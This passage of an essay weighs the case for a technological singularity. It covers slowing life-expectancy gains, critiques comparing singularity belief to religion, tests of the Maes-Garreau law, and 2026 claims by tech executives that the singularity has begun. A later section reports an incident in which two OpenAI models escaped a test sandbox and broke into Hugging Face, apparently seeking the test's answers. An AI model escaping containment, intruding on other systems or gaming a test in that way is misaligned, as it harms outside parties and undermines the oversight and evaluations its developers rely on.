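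Optimistic demographers expected that slower pace. James Vaupel wrote in his 2004 article *In Methuselah's Mould* that life expectancy had risen by 2.5 years per decade since 1840 and would keep rising at that rate, perhaps a little faster. He thought it might reach 100 in six decades, "but not 500".

S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues tested this expectation in 2024. They compared death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) with those in the United States. From these rates they calculated how fast life expectancy was rising, how many recent newborns would reach 100, and how far death rates would have to fall to raise life expectancy by another year.

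Life expectancy in the nine long-lived populations rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, but the gains slowed from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s, according to ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*. About 5% of girls and 1.8% of boys across all the populations would live to 100, with the highest figures in Hong Kong, at 12.8% and 4.4%. Olshansky and colleagues thought 15% of women and 5% of men reaching 100 would be an optimistic result for most countries this century.

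They also found that further gains get harder. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024) reports that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% cut in deaths at every age, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut. The men's figure is close to the 10% in the example above. Escape velocity would require a cut of that size every year, which would lower men's death rates at every age by almost two-thirds after ten years. Preventing early deaths can't achieve this, because Olshansky calculated that eliminating every death before age 50 would add at most a year and a half to life expectancy.

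### Is there a limit, or only a slowdown?

De Grey accepted the data but not the paper's title, which calls radical life extension implausible in this century. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, he says the evidence shows only that large gains will need breakthroughs against ageing, and that the paper gives no basis for calling those breakthroughs implausible. The biologist Steven Austad praised the study as an account of the recent past. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 was already alive. He says the paper does not affect the bet, because both men always agreed that nobody would reach 150 without a breakthrough.

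This is a fair criticism of the title but not of the paper's conclusion, which applies only until scientists can slow ageing itself. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" in UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. He and de Grey disagree about how likely a breakthrough is, and past death rates can't settle that. But those rates do show that ordinary medical progress isn't leading to escape velocity, so anyone who expects it soon needs other evidence.

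Newer research casts some doubt on the idea of a fixed limit. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. Gains slowed sharply in the regions with the shortest lives but much less in the top tenth. If the longest-lived people were close to a biological limit, we would expect the opposite. The overall slowdown was strongly associated with deaths between 55 and 74, ages at which better health care and habits can still help. But even the best regions were nowhere near escape velocity:

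| Population | Years of life expectancy gained per year |
| --- | --- |
| Long-term trend since 1840 (Vaupel) | 0.25 |
| Longest-lived populations, 2010s (Olshansky) | 0.15 |
| Top tenth of European regions, men, 2010s (Bonnet and colleagues) | 0.21 |
| Top tenth of European regions, women, 2010s (Bonnet and colleagues) | 0.12 |
| Escape velocity | More than 1 |

All these figures have a weakness that de Grey pointed out in 2004. Official life expectancy assumes that today's death rates will never change, so it underestimates how long people will live if medicine improves. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) avoids this by forecasting how long people born in each year will live. Life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gains are 37% to 52%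 smaller, depending on the method. Doubling the expected future improvement in death rates raises the gain only to 0.32 years, because few people now die young, which leaves little to gain at those ages.

A treatment that slowed ageing could still make all these projections obsolete. One candidate is partial reprogramming, which tries to reverse some of the chemical changes that cells accumulate with age. In Ball's *The tech lords’ quest for eternal life*, the longevity writer Andrew Steele says that it has modestly extended the lives of mice but that "nothing is clinic-ready yet". He still thinks $100 billion might buy serious progress. A successful trial in one disease would be encouraging, but to support the forecast, a treatment would have to cut deaths from most causes, and better treatments would have to follow every few years.

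Superhuman AI might find such treatments, but Kelly's point about experiments applies especially here, since even a very intelligent machine could not quickly show that a drug adds thirty years to a human life. AI could therefore advance a long way before medicine caught up. Something like this has already happened. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) admits that ChatGPT surprised him, but says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since he debated Kurzweil in 2008. He is too harsh about cancer, because drugs that help the immune system attack tumours have greatly improved survival for some patients. But he is right that machines have become much more capable while people still age much as before.

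## Is belief in the singularity a form of religion?

Many religions promise an end to death too, and critics have long mocked the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds". Some evangelical Christians believe that at the Rapture, Christ will lift believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. An early version of the joke, "the Rapture for nerds", comes from Ken MacLeod's science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), which Shalizi reviews in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. The novelist Cory Doctorow admits that he and Charles Stross (2004) "nicked" the title of their book *The Rapture of the Nerds* from MacLeod.

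Some people who compare belief in the singularity to religion are at least half serious. Doctorow wrote in his introduction to an interview with Kurzweil, *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, that he couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* calls it science fiction's "faith-based initiative". Horgan has called it an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy, and uses the word "cult" against its wealthy backers.

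### Kapor, Gray and Geraci

Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, called the singularity "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people". Intelligent design is the claim that living things show signs of a designer, and most biologists regard it as creationism presented as science. Kapor was therefore accusing believers of passing off a religious impulse as a technical argument.

The philosopher John Gray argues that apocalyptic myths outlived the faith that produced them, and that modern people keep reviving them in secular form. He cites the singularity as an example because, like the apocalypse, it would interrupt history and transform the world.

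Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. He uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for the belief that computers will become transcendently intelligent and that people will upload their minds into them. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, attributes this belief to the Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. He follows its spread through Rolling Stone, IEEE Spectrum and American government reports. Geraci and Robinson list some of the ancient texts he compares with the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, including Revelation and two Jewish apocalypses, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. The main parallels are roughly these:

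| Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
| --- | --- |
| Good and evil divide the world | Machine and biology divide it |
| The faithful feel like strangers in a corrupt world | Minds are stuck in bodies that forget, age and die |
| God will soon create a perfect new world | Machine intelligence will soon transform the universe |
| The faithful will receive pure, immortal bodies | People will live on as software |

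### Fedorov and Teilhard

Critics also point to two religious thinkers who had similar ideas when few or no computers existed. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, believed that humanity's "common task" was to defeat death through science, bring back everyone who had ever lived, and settle other worlds to make room for them. Stross named a blog post, "Federov's Rapture", after him, and believers discussed it in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross*.

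The likeness is startling in places. Moravec has predicted "wholesale resurrection" by superintelligent archaeologists, and the physicist Frank Tipler has argued that future computers will simulate every person who ever lived. Fedorov thought sons had a duty to resurrect their fathers, and Kurzweil has kept his late father's papers, hoping that an AI can one day recreate him.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought evolution was moving towards ever greater complexity and consciousness. He believed that human thought already formed a layer around the Earth and would eventually converge on an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. Tipler borrowed the term for his own theory.

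Teilhard is also linked to transhumanism through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word and wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. Huxley wanted "a new religion" centred on evolution and based on the findings of science. So transhumanism has religious ancestors, and Kurzweil's picture of evolution heading towards something godlike probably does too. But Good's argument shows no obvious influence from either man. It starts from the observation that designing machines is an intellectual activity, which people can accept without any theology.

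### What the resemblance can show

The comparison to religion combines three accusations: that the singularity resembles an end-times story, that fear of death motivates believers, and that they believe on faith, without adequate arguments. A critic could prove any one of these without proving the others.

Geraci's comparison of texts is enough to establish a resemblance, but to show that the Bible caused the belief, he would also have to show that people without a Judaeo-Christian background are less likely to hold it. He does say that other approaches to AI are common in Japan. But in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers from Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level machines within 30 years, while those from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Although the question was about machines rather than paradise, and Asia has many cultures, this result counts against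 the idea that such forecasts come from the Book of Revelation.

The resemblance also has limits. According to Geraci and Robinson, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld noted that digital technology might offer some of the advantages that religions promise, but found its enthusiasts at odds with most of what Christians mean by transcendence. Other religious people are more welcoming. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, argues that the singularity is compatible with religious views but isn't a religion in itself.

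Another difficulty with the comparison to religion is that end-times stories contain both salvation and damnation. If either counts as a match, almost any forecast of enormous change will resemble a religious one. The immortality Kurzweil predicts looks like the Rapture, and Yudkowsky's fear that AI will kill everyone looks like the Last Judgment.

Some theories that sound like scripture are true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it reminded them of Genesis. Astronomers later found strong evidence for it in the radiation left over from the early universe.

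### Are the forecasters afraid of dying?

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), connects the singularity with "terror management theory", the psychological idea that people adopt comforting beliefs to cope with knowing they will die. Scaruffi makes a similar point about the largely atheist world of high technology in *Intelligence is not Artificial*. He says traditional religions could offer only faith in a god's mercy, while the new one offers a remedy for death on Earth.

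The claim that belief in the singularity is a form of religion is about believers' psychology, so it needs psychological evidence, such as the dates they predict. If believers are hoping to be saved, they should expect the technology to arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the author Joel Garreau. By Kelly's account, Maes had collected public predictions of mind uploading and found that each person expected it at about the time they would turn seventy. This would be strong evidence, but nobody kept the data.

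Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, properly tested the law. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, such as the midpoint of a range or the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die.

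They found that only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That isn't much more than chance would produce. If the predictions had been scattered evenly over the thirty years before and after each expected death, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window.

A second check gave an even clearer result. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say it was 50 years away and a 60-year-old would say 20, so age and waiting time would have a correlation of −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, almost zero, in a later version of the same data.

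Armstrong and Sotala found instead that forecasters favored dates about 20 years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. One explanation is that forecasters who say "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before they retire. This unflattering motive concerns careers rather than eternal life, so the pattern is closer to Shermer's joke that the singularity will always be ten years away than to belief in the Rapture.

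Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence of bias among experts, and about two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the favoured range. They were more troubled that experts and non-experts gave such similar answers, and that the experts disagreed so widely with one another. Both findings are good reasons to distrust the dates, whatever the forecasters' motives.

These tests don't fully rule out wishful thinking among believers. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone's life, whereas uploading might, so the law could still hold for the predictions Maes collected. Forecasters might also put AI comfortably within their lifetimes rather than right at the end. AI Impacts suggests also checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner, as they should if their forecasts are wishful. Wishful thinking doesn't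 easily explain the views of people like Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence and thinks the result will be bad unless people work hard to prevent it.

### Do believers rely on faith?

Proudfoot's best evidence of faith comes from Kurzweil's views on uploading. Kurzweil thinks that a person is a pattern of information, so someone whose pattern survives in a computer survives too. But he also accepts that if engineers copied his mind while he was alive, the copy would not be him. Proudfoot argues that this admission refutes his theory, yet he keeps it "despite these dilemmas". She compares this with Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems false to one's own understanding.

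Proudfoot is equally critical of the promise of resurrection. The surviving traces of the past will be consistent with many different histories, so even a superhuman machine studying them might not know which people to bring back. It is also unclear why the machine would want to. Tipler thinks it would feel obliged to honour its "ultimate parents", but Proudfoot replies that this is a human attitude, which the machine may not share.

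These objections seriously weaken the case for Moravec's and Tipler's version of heaven, but not the case for an intelligence explosion, because Good never claimed that machines would resurrect the dead.

In another chapter of the collection edited by Eden and colleagues, Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues criticise belief in the intelligence explosion itself. They compare the explosion to the miracles of Christianity because it would be momentous, nobody can see it, and it lies far from the present. In their view, belief in such an event is justified only by direct perception or by a valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. They call anyone who believes without either a "fideist", someone who relies on faith alone.

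Nobody has perceived the singularity, so Bringsjord and his colleagues turn to Chalmers's version of Good's argument, which runs from human-level AI to AI above the human level and then to superintelligence. They accept that the argument is valid but deny that its premises are probable. First, the human mind might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. Second, computers in 2012 weren't close to human level. A bright toddler could use language far better than any of them, and none could reliably turn the mathematical description of a simple function into a working program. They admit that this second point "isn't much of an argument". Finally, they searched the believers' writings and found no account of what a superhuman machine could do that people can't, apart from working faster.

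The examples from 2012 now count against them, because AI systems converse fluently and write programs from ordinary English descriptions. By Bringsjord's own standards, the premise that human-level AI is coming is therefore much more probable than it was. The possibility that minds exceed ordinary computers shows that the premise isn't certain, but it could still be probable. Vinge answered the last complaint in the same volume. He agreed that speeding up the software of 2012 would be pointless, but argued that a program that could pass for a person and ran much faster would already be superhuman in a weak sense.

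Their standard of proof is also odd. Someone who gives each of the three steps a probability of 0.6, assuming the one before, meets it because each premise is probable. But the probability of all three is only about 0.22, too low to justify expecting a singularity. And if a premise is as likely to be false as true, the rational response on their own account is to be agnostic. A skeptic calling the singularity baloney needs an argument that it is unlikely.

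"Fideist" may be the wrong word. Commenters in the LessWrong thread pointed out that Bringsjord admits that believers have arguments and tries to rebut them. If those arguments fail, the believers have made a mistake, which is different from relying on faith. A refusal to change one's mind would be better evidence of faith. Vinge said in advance what he would expect to see if no singularity were coming, and people who rely on faith alone don't usually do that. Bringsjord and his colleagues acknowledge that the singularity could happen even if everyone who believes in it is a fideist.

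### Psychoanalysing believers and skeptics

Yudkowsky has long complained that critics hear "geek religion" instead of any of the three theses he distinguished. In a recorded conversation with Aaronson about the "rapture of the nerds", he said that critics recognise a familiar fantasy and fill in the rest, then object to eternal life or a coming utopia even if nobody has mentioned either. This is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's own thesis, but it works less well for Kurzweil, who did promise eternal life.

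Yudkowsky gives a more general reply in Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Asked why it is wrong to call the singularity an escapist fantasy, he answers that Horgan is "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Whether a self-improving AI would take off or fizzle out depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would be escapist in either case, so finding escapists among the believers is very weak evidence about which will happen.

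If some people would believe in the singularity whether or not it was coming, their confidence isn't evidence for or against it, and somebody still has to examine the question. The charge that their belief is religious is therefore a fair reply to a believer who says "trust me", and to anyone impressed by how many clever people agree. It doesn't answer an argument that a skeptic can check independently.

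Skeptics have psychological habits too. In the same conversation, Aaronson guessed that superhuman AI was a few thousand years away. Yudkowsky suggested that AI felt extremely hard to Aaronson, so he had picked a number that sounded equally impressive rather than estimating the time. Aaronson replied, "I think that's basically correct." He had already stressed how uncertain he was, and he never called the idea impossible.

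People can easily assume, without much thought, that the future will resemble the past. Yudkowsky gave the example of a forecaster who always expects AI to take about as long again as it has taken so far. If AI took a hundred years in total, this forecaster would be predicting another century of work two days before it arrived. Nordhaus and Thorstad can't fairly be accused of this, because they looked for evidence of an approaching break and explained why they didn't find it convincing. Someone who has only noticed that the singularity sounds like a religion hasn't examined that evidence.

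## Why do the skeptics and prominent technology entrepreneurs disagree?

RationalWiki says that high-tech billionaires do not much like the baloney position, and cites a 2010 Scientific American column by John Horgan. Horgan was responding to a long, friendly article about Kurzweil in the Sunday business section of the New York Times. He objected to what he took to be its message, that readers should take the singularity seriously because smart, accomplished people believe in it.

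Horgan named several of those people. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, had praised Kurzweil's books. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Peter Diamandis, the head of the X Prize Foundation, admired Kurzweil. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, had helped him set up Singularity University at a NASA research centre in California.

This is weak evidence that these five men expected a singularity, and it doesn't show that billionaires dislike skeptics. Gates could have thought Kurzweil a good forecaster of computing without expecting to merge with a computer by 2045. Diamandis was more committed, since he and Kurzweil had announced the university together in 2009. But its stated mission was to teach leaders to apply fast-improving technologies to the world's big problems, which someone could support while thinking the singularity is nonsense. Executives paid up to $25,000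 for its courses, presumably to help their businesses. Brin has since gone further, saying that humanity appeared to be approaching the singularity, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*.

By 2025 Horgan no longer found the belief funny. He wrote that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Marc Andreessen and Thiel were all into "some version of the Singularity", but he used the word very broadly. He followed Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* in counting space colonisation among its main components, along with superintelligence and immortality. His evidence about Bezos is a clip in which Bezos argues that people who stay on Earth will have to limit their numbers and their use of energy. Someone could accept this argument and still believe that no machine will outthink a person.

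### What the founders say now

Public statements by the heads of AI companies are better evidence of what they believe. In June 2025 Altman, who runs OpenAI, published the essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He thought the take-off had already started but that daily life would change gradually, as people got used to each new ability. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out how careful the essay was. Altman called AI's help to AI researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and said this was not the same as a system updating its own code without people.

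Executives became bolder in 2026. Shivam and Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, between them record these statements:

| 2026 | Speaker | Statement | What the speaker seems to mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January and July | Elon Musk | We are in the singularity | He gave no definition |
| May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | We are in its foothills | An early stage, with today's AI agents as a dress rehearsal |
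| July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | We are in it now | A moment on one long exponential curve |
| August | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | The world entered it on 1 January | A turning point in long-term trends |
| October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | It began this year | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up |

Nobody in the table, except possibly Musk, claimed that Good's ultraintelligent machine exists or that minds greater than ours are now driving progress, as Vinge's definition requires.

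Musk's statements are hard to assess because he didn't explain them. Marcus writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk has been saying something similar since 2017. If so, the fact that he repeated it in 2026 is little evidence that anything had changed.

In the July interview, Altman said that "this is the moment", but also that the change belonged to "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. An exponential curve has no special moment, as Anil Seth points out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, so this one would have looked just as dramatic to Altman in 2016 or 2006. Even if progress is exponential, that doesn't support his claim that 2026 is the turning point.

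*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts the gradual change Altman describes with Kurzweil's "unmistakable break". Their views are closer than this contrast suggests, because only unenhanced people would see Kurzweil's break. Altman in effect belongs to the accelerating change school, but he puts the date about twenty years earlier.

### Stripe's numbers and Clark's lecture

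In a letter to investors, the Collison brothers of the online payments company Stripe announced that the singularity had begun. Primack and Lawler (2026) obtained the letter and broke the story on 19 August in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. Patrick Collison had already been using the word for months. He opened the company's conference on 29 April by calling the date "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026).

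The brothers admitted in the letter that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", and said they meant a major inflection point. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports that their evidence included a sharp rise in new firms. Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year, the biggest jump it had seen. It also said that the median new customer in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

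Those numbers are striking, but 88% of the companies on Forbes's list of the top fifty in AI use Stripe, so its business is unusually exposed to the AI boom. In a broader analysis of US Census data, the Nasdaq Economic Institute found that the number of one-person firms had risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had stayed roughly flat. AI tools may well be letting people start businesses without hiring anyone. Nordhaus would want to see productivity and wages accelerating before he called this an economic singularity, and a skeptic could accept all of Stripe's data and still doubt that a singularity is coming, since the Internet also produced a rush of new companies.

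Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes closest to the traditional idea. On 17 October he gave a lecture in Bangkok during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and he published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defines the singularity there as a large, AI-driven increase in the pace of science and technology that people find hard to keep up with, and he quotes Vinge in support. But in the sentence he quotes, "greater-than-human intelligence" drives progress, whereas most of Clark's examples involve AI helping with research that people direct: solutions to old mathematical problems, new drug candidates, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate. In his introduction to the text he says only that we are in the "early stages".

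Clark does at least address the skeptics' best argument. He accepts that research productivity has been falling for half a century, but thinks AI can make up for this by adding vast numbers of researchers. 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile of Clark on a Chinese news site, reports him as saying that the world has about ten million researchers today and could one day have a billion virtual ones. A hundredfold increase would be enormous if the virtual scientists were competent and laboratories could run their experiments. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies here, because a billion biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow.

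Clark also described an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American GDP reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* calls this a rise of nearly 50% from $30.77 trillion, but it is 43%, or a little over 9% a year for four years. The scenario is not a forecast, but official statistics would show whether growth that fast had happened, while the claim that "we are in the singularity" can't be tested that way.

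### Marcus, Russell and Bostrom reply

Altman's remark came out days after OpenAI disclosed an accident in which two of its models escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were apparently looking for the answers to the test. In his July post, Musk was replying to someone who had listed this and other recent events. So the disagreement was partly about whether the break-in was a sign of the singularity.

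James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thought it was, and said that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would also involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson is right about the incident, but Good's argument doesn't depend on machines having their own goals. A system that designed ever better successors because its owners told it to would cause the same intelligence explosion. The better objection is that breaking into a website takes different skills from designing a better AI.

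Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined "singularity". He was right about Musk, but Clark offered a definition some months later. Marcus tries several definitions himself and finds that the world in 2026 meets none of them. People can still switch AI off, and they haven't merged with computers, which Kurzweil expects them to do. Marcus calls the idea that Good's machine exists "laughable". He had made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks that would require expert ability, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay or making a Nobel-worthy discovery. By his own count, AI can do no more than two of them.

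That refutes any claim that Good's ultraintelligent machine has arrived. It's a weaker argument against the claim that the process leading to such a machine has begun, because a machine could speed up AI research a great deal without being able to write a decent film. Marcus seems to accept this. He calls Hassabis's "foothills" statement safer, and he thinks superintelligence may come someday, though probably not this decade. He also points out that some companies have quietly rehired people after boasting that AI had replaced them, but this is better evidence about their managers' judgment than about the singularity.

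Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, went further and doubted that Altman believed it. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If that is still in the future, the loop in which AI builds better AI can't be running at full strength now. This is a strong reply to anyone using Good's definition, but Altman probably wasn't, so he may have been sincere about a much smaller claim.

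Nick Bostrom is more sympathetic. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where someone can cross the event horizon without noticing but can never go back. If the comparison holds, life feeling normal in 2026 isn't evidence that the singularity hasn't begun. It doesn't help Altman either, since he couldn't feel the crossing. Bostrom bases his own view on an observable limit of current systems, which is that they can't keep learning from experience once they are in use. He says working with one is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day at the job. He therefore sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

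### The founders who disagree

Many technology founders have sided with the skeptics, including Paul Allen of Microsoft, Mitch Kapor of Lotus, Gordon Moore of Intel, T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor and Jeff Hawkins of Palm.

The most important dissenter today is Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". He had said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. These views are consistent, because someone who thinks machines already match people, and sees no break in history, has a reason to doubt that one was coming. His critics can answer that his definition of AGI is generous.

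Yann LeCun is easily mistaken for a singularity skeptic. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 and started a company, AMI, because he considers large language models "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". But AMI raised $1.03 billion to pursue machine intelligence by another method, and Hoque calls LeCun "no singularity denier" in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*. LeCun disagrees with Altman about the method, and perhaps about the timeline.

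RationalWiki's generalisation is false about technology billionaires as a group, since Allen, Moore and Huang all became billionaires. It fits the leaders of the biggest AI companies much better, but nobody has polled them, and a chief executive who tells a podcast that the singularity is here gets far more attention than one who says business is going well. Most of the older dissenters spoke between 2006 and 2011, and neither Moore nor Allen lived to see the AI of 2026. We can't know whether they would have changed their minds, as Hofstadter did.

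### Money, inside knowledge and experience

Skeptics' favorite explanation is money. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the people at OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". This is plausible, because a company that says it is about to build the most important machine in history can ask investors for more money than one that sells useful office software. Forbes put Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September, a month before his lecture. Horgan wondered in 2010 whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecasts or was just trying to sell books, lectures and health supplements. Kurzweil now advises a brain-computer interface company, according to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), so he has a new interest in persuading people that they will merge with machines.

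But money doesn't explain Huang's disbelief in the singularity, since he profits from enthusiasm about AI as much as anyone. A cynic could reply that he plays it down because frightened governments might restrict his customers, and that may be true. But if self-interest can explain both Altman's belief and Huang's disbelief, it can't explain why they disagree.

Clark's history also counts against this theory. He was a reporter at Bloomberg until 2016, when he told a colleague that he was leaving because AI mattered more than anything else. Nobody could have known then that the move would make him rich. His wealth came from acting on the belief, so it can't be why he first held it, though it may make the belief harder to give up.

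A more flattering explanation, which is partly true, is that founders know things the public doesn't. OpenAI said one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was more capable than anything it had released, and in October the company published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was higher when it included unreleased models.

Still, inside knowledge can't account for much of the disagreement. The Collisons run a payments company, and Kurzweil's admirers in 2010 had no access to a secret superhuman AI. Insiders' advantage may not last long either. Shivam cites an analysis of release dates in which Anthropic released a new frontier model about every 60 days in 2026, so outsiders can often test something new within months. People with similar access have also drawn different conclusions. LeCun spent years inside one of the largest AI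 laboratories and left thinking that its main method wouldn't work.

The founders' views can usefully be compared with those of their own employees. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways to slow frontier AI development in case automated AI research began to compound faster than institutions could follow. The signatories see the systems every day, and most of them are not famous. They evidently consider an intelligence explosion possible enough to plan for, which skeptics who call the singularity "baloney" would not accept. But they described it as a future possibility and did not claim that it had already begun.

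The last explanation, a psychological one, is that people who grew rich from exponential growth may expect more of it. Stripe's revenue rose by 41% in the first half of 2026, and anyone who sees such growth every day might start to think the whole world is accelerating. Moore is the best counterexample, since he made his fortune from the most famous exponential trend in technology and still doubted that it led to a singularity. Allen, Hawkins and Rodgers also made money from computers without becoming believers in the singularity.

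A selection effect seems more likely. Suppose that in 2010 a hundred talented people each bet their careers on a different technology, and only AI took off. By 2026 the person who chose AI, having always expected great things from it, would be running a large company and giving interviews. The other ninety-nine would be just as confident about fusion or flying cars, but they wouldn't be interviewed. This explanation doesn't require founders to be lying, to have special knowledge or even to have changed their minds, because we would hear from believers in AI whether or not a singularity was coming.

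Part of the disagreement is about terminology rather than facts. Crowcroft accepts that AI is slowly taking over more of the work of improving AI but, like Szabo, sees nothing new in using tools to make better tools. Clark calls the same trend the singularity. He and Crowcroft could probably agree on most of what has happened so far.

### Does it matter who says it?

Horgan replied to the Times that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. That argument works better against Gates or the motivational speaker Tony Robbins, who appeared in one of Kurzweil's films, than against Hassabis, because building AI systems does teach people something about what those systems can do. But it doesn't make anyone an authority on economic growth or on whether ideas get harder to find, and a singularity depends on those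 too.

Skeptics who reject arguments from authority can't consistently rely on a list of eminent doubters headed by Moore and Allen. Moore also admitted that he didn't know why he was skeptical.

The argument from self-interest is better, but people often take it too far. A motive to exaggerate makes a statement weaker evidence without making it evidence for the opposite. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives a 10% chance that a singularity is under way, and that a founder with a lot to gain would announce one 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't. The announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If it came from a person with nothing to gain, who would make it just as often if it were true but only 10% of the time if it weren't, the estimate should rise to 50%.

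Agreement among founders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their announcements aren't independent. The founders compete for the same investors and read one another's posts, and Marcus thinks that Altman was "simply aping Elon". Five independent announcements of that first kind would raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 46%, but five from these founders should raise it less.

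Some of these executives want AI development to slow down, which is evidence against the charge of hype because companies that only wanted to sell more AI would be unlikely to ask for limits on it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told ABC News (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026) that government should have a narrow power to block the release of unsafe systems. In September 2026 he called on the whole industry to pace its development, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed, two months after saying that the singularity had arrived.

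Cynics reply that warning people a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. IBTimes UK quotes critics who accuse Altman of selling superintelligence and fear at once. Cynics also argue that warnings can hurt a competitor. Altman called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying", and later said it made him nervous that some people think their model is safe because it is "a nice guy". Finally, they argue that a company loses little by endorsing a slowdown that would apply to everyone and may never happen.

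Actions that cost a company money are therefore better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. In April Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model because of the harm the model could do to computer security. The decision presumably cost Anthropic sales, though it also brought a lot of publicity. It suggests that Anthropic believes its systems are dangerous, but it doesn't show that the company is right, and it has no direct bearing on whether those systems will set off an intelligence explosion.

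### Is the singularity a distraction?

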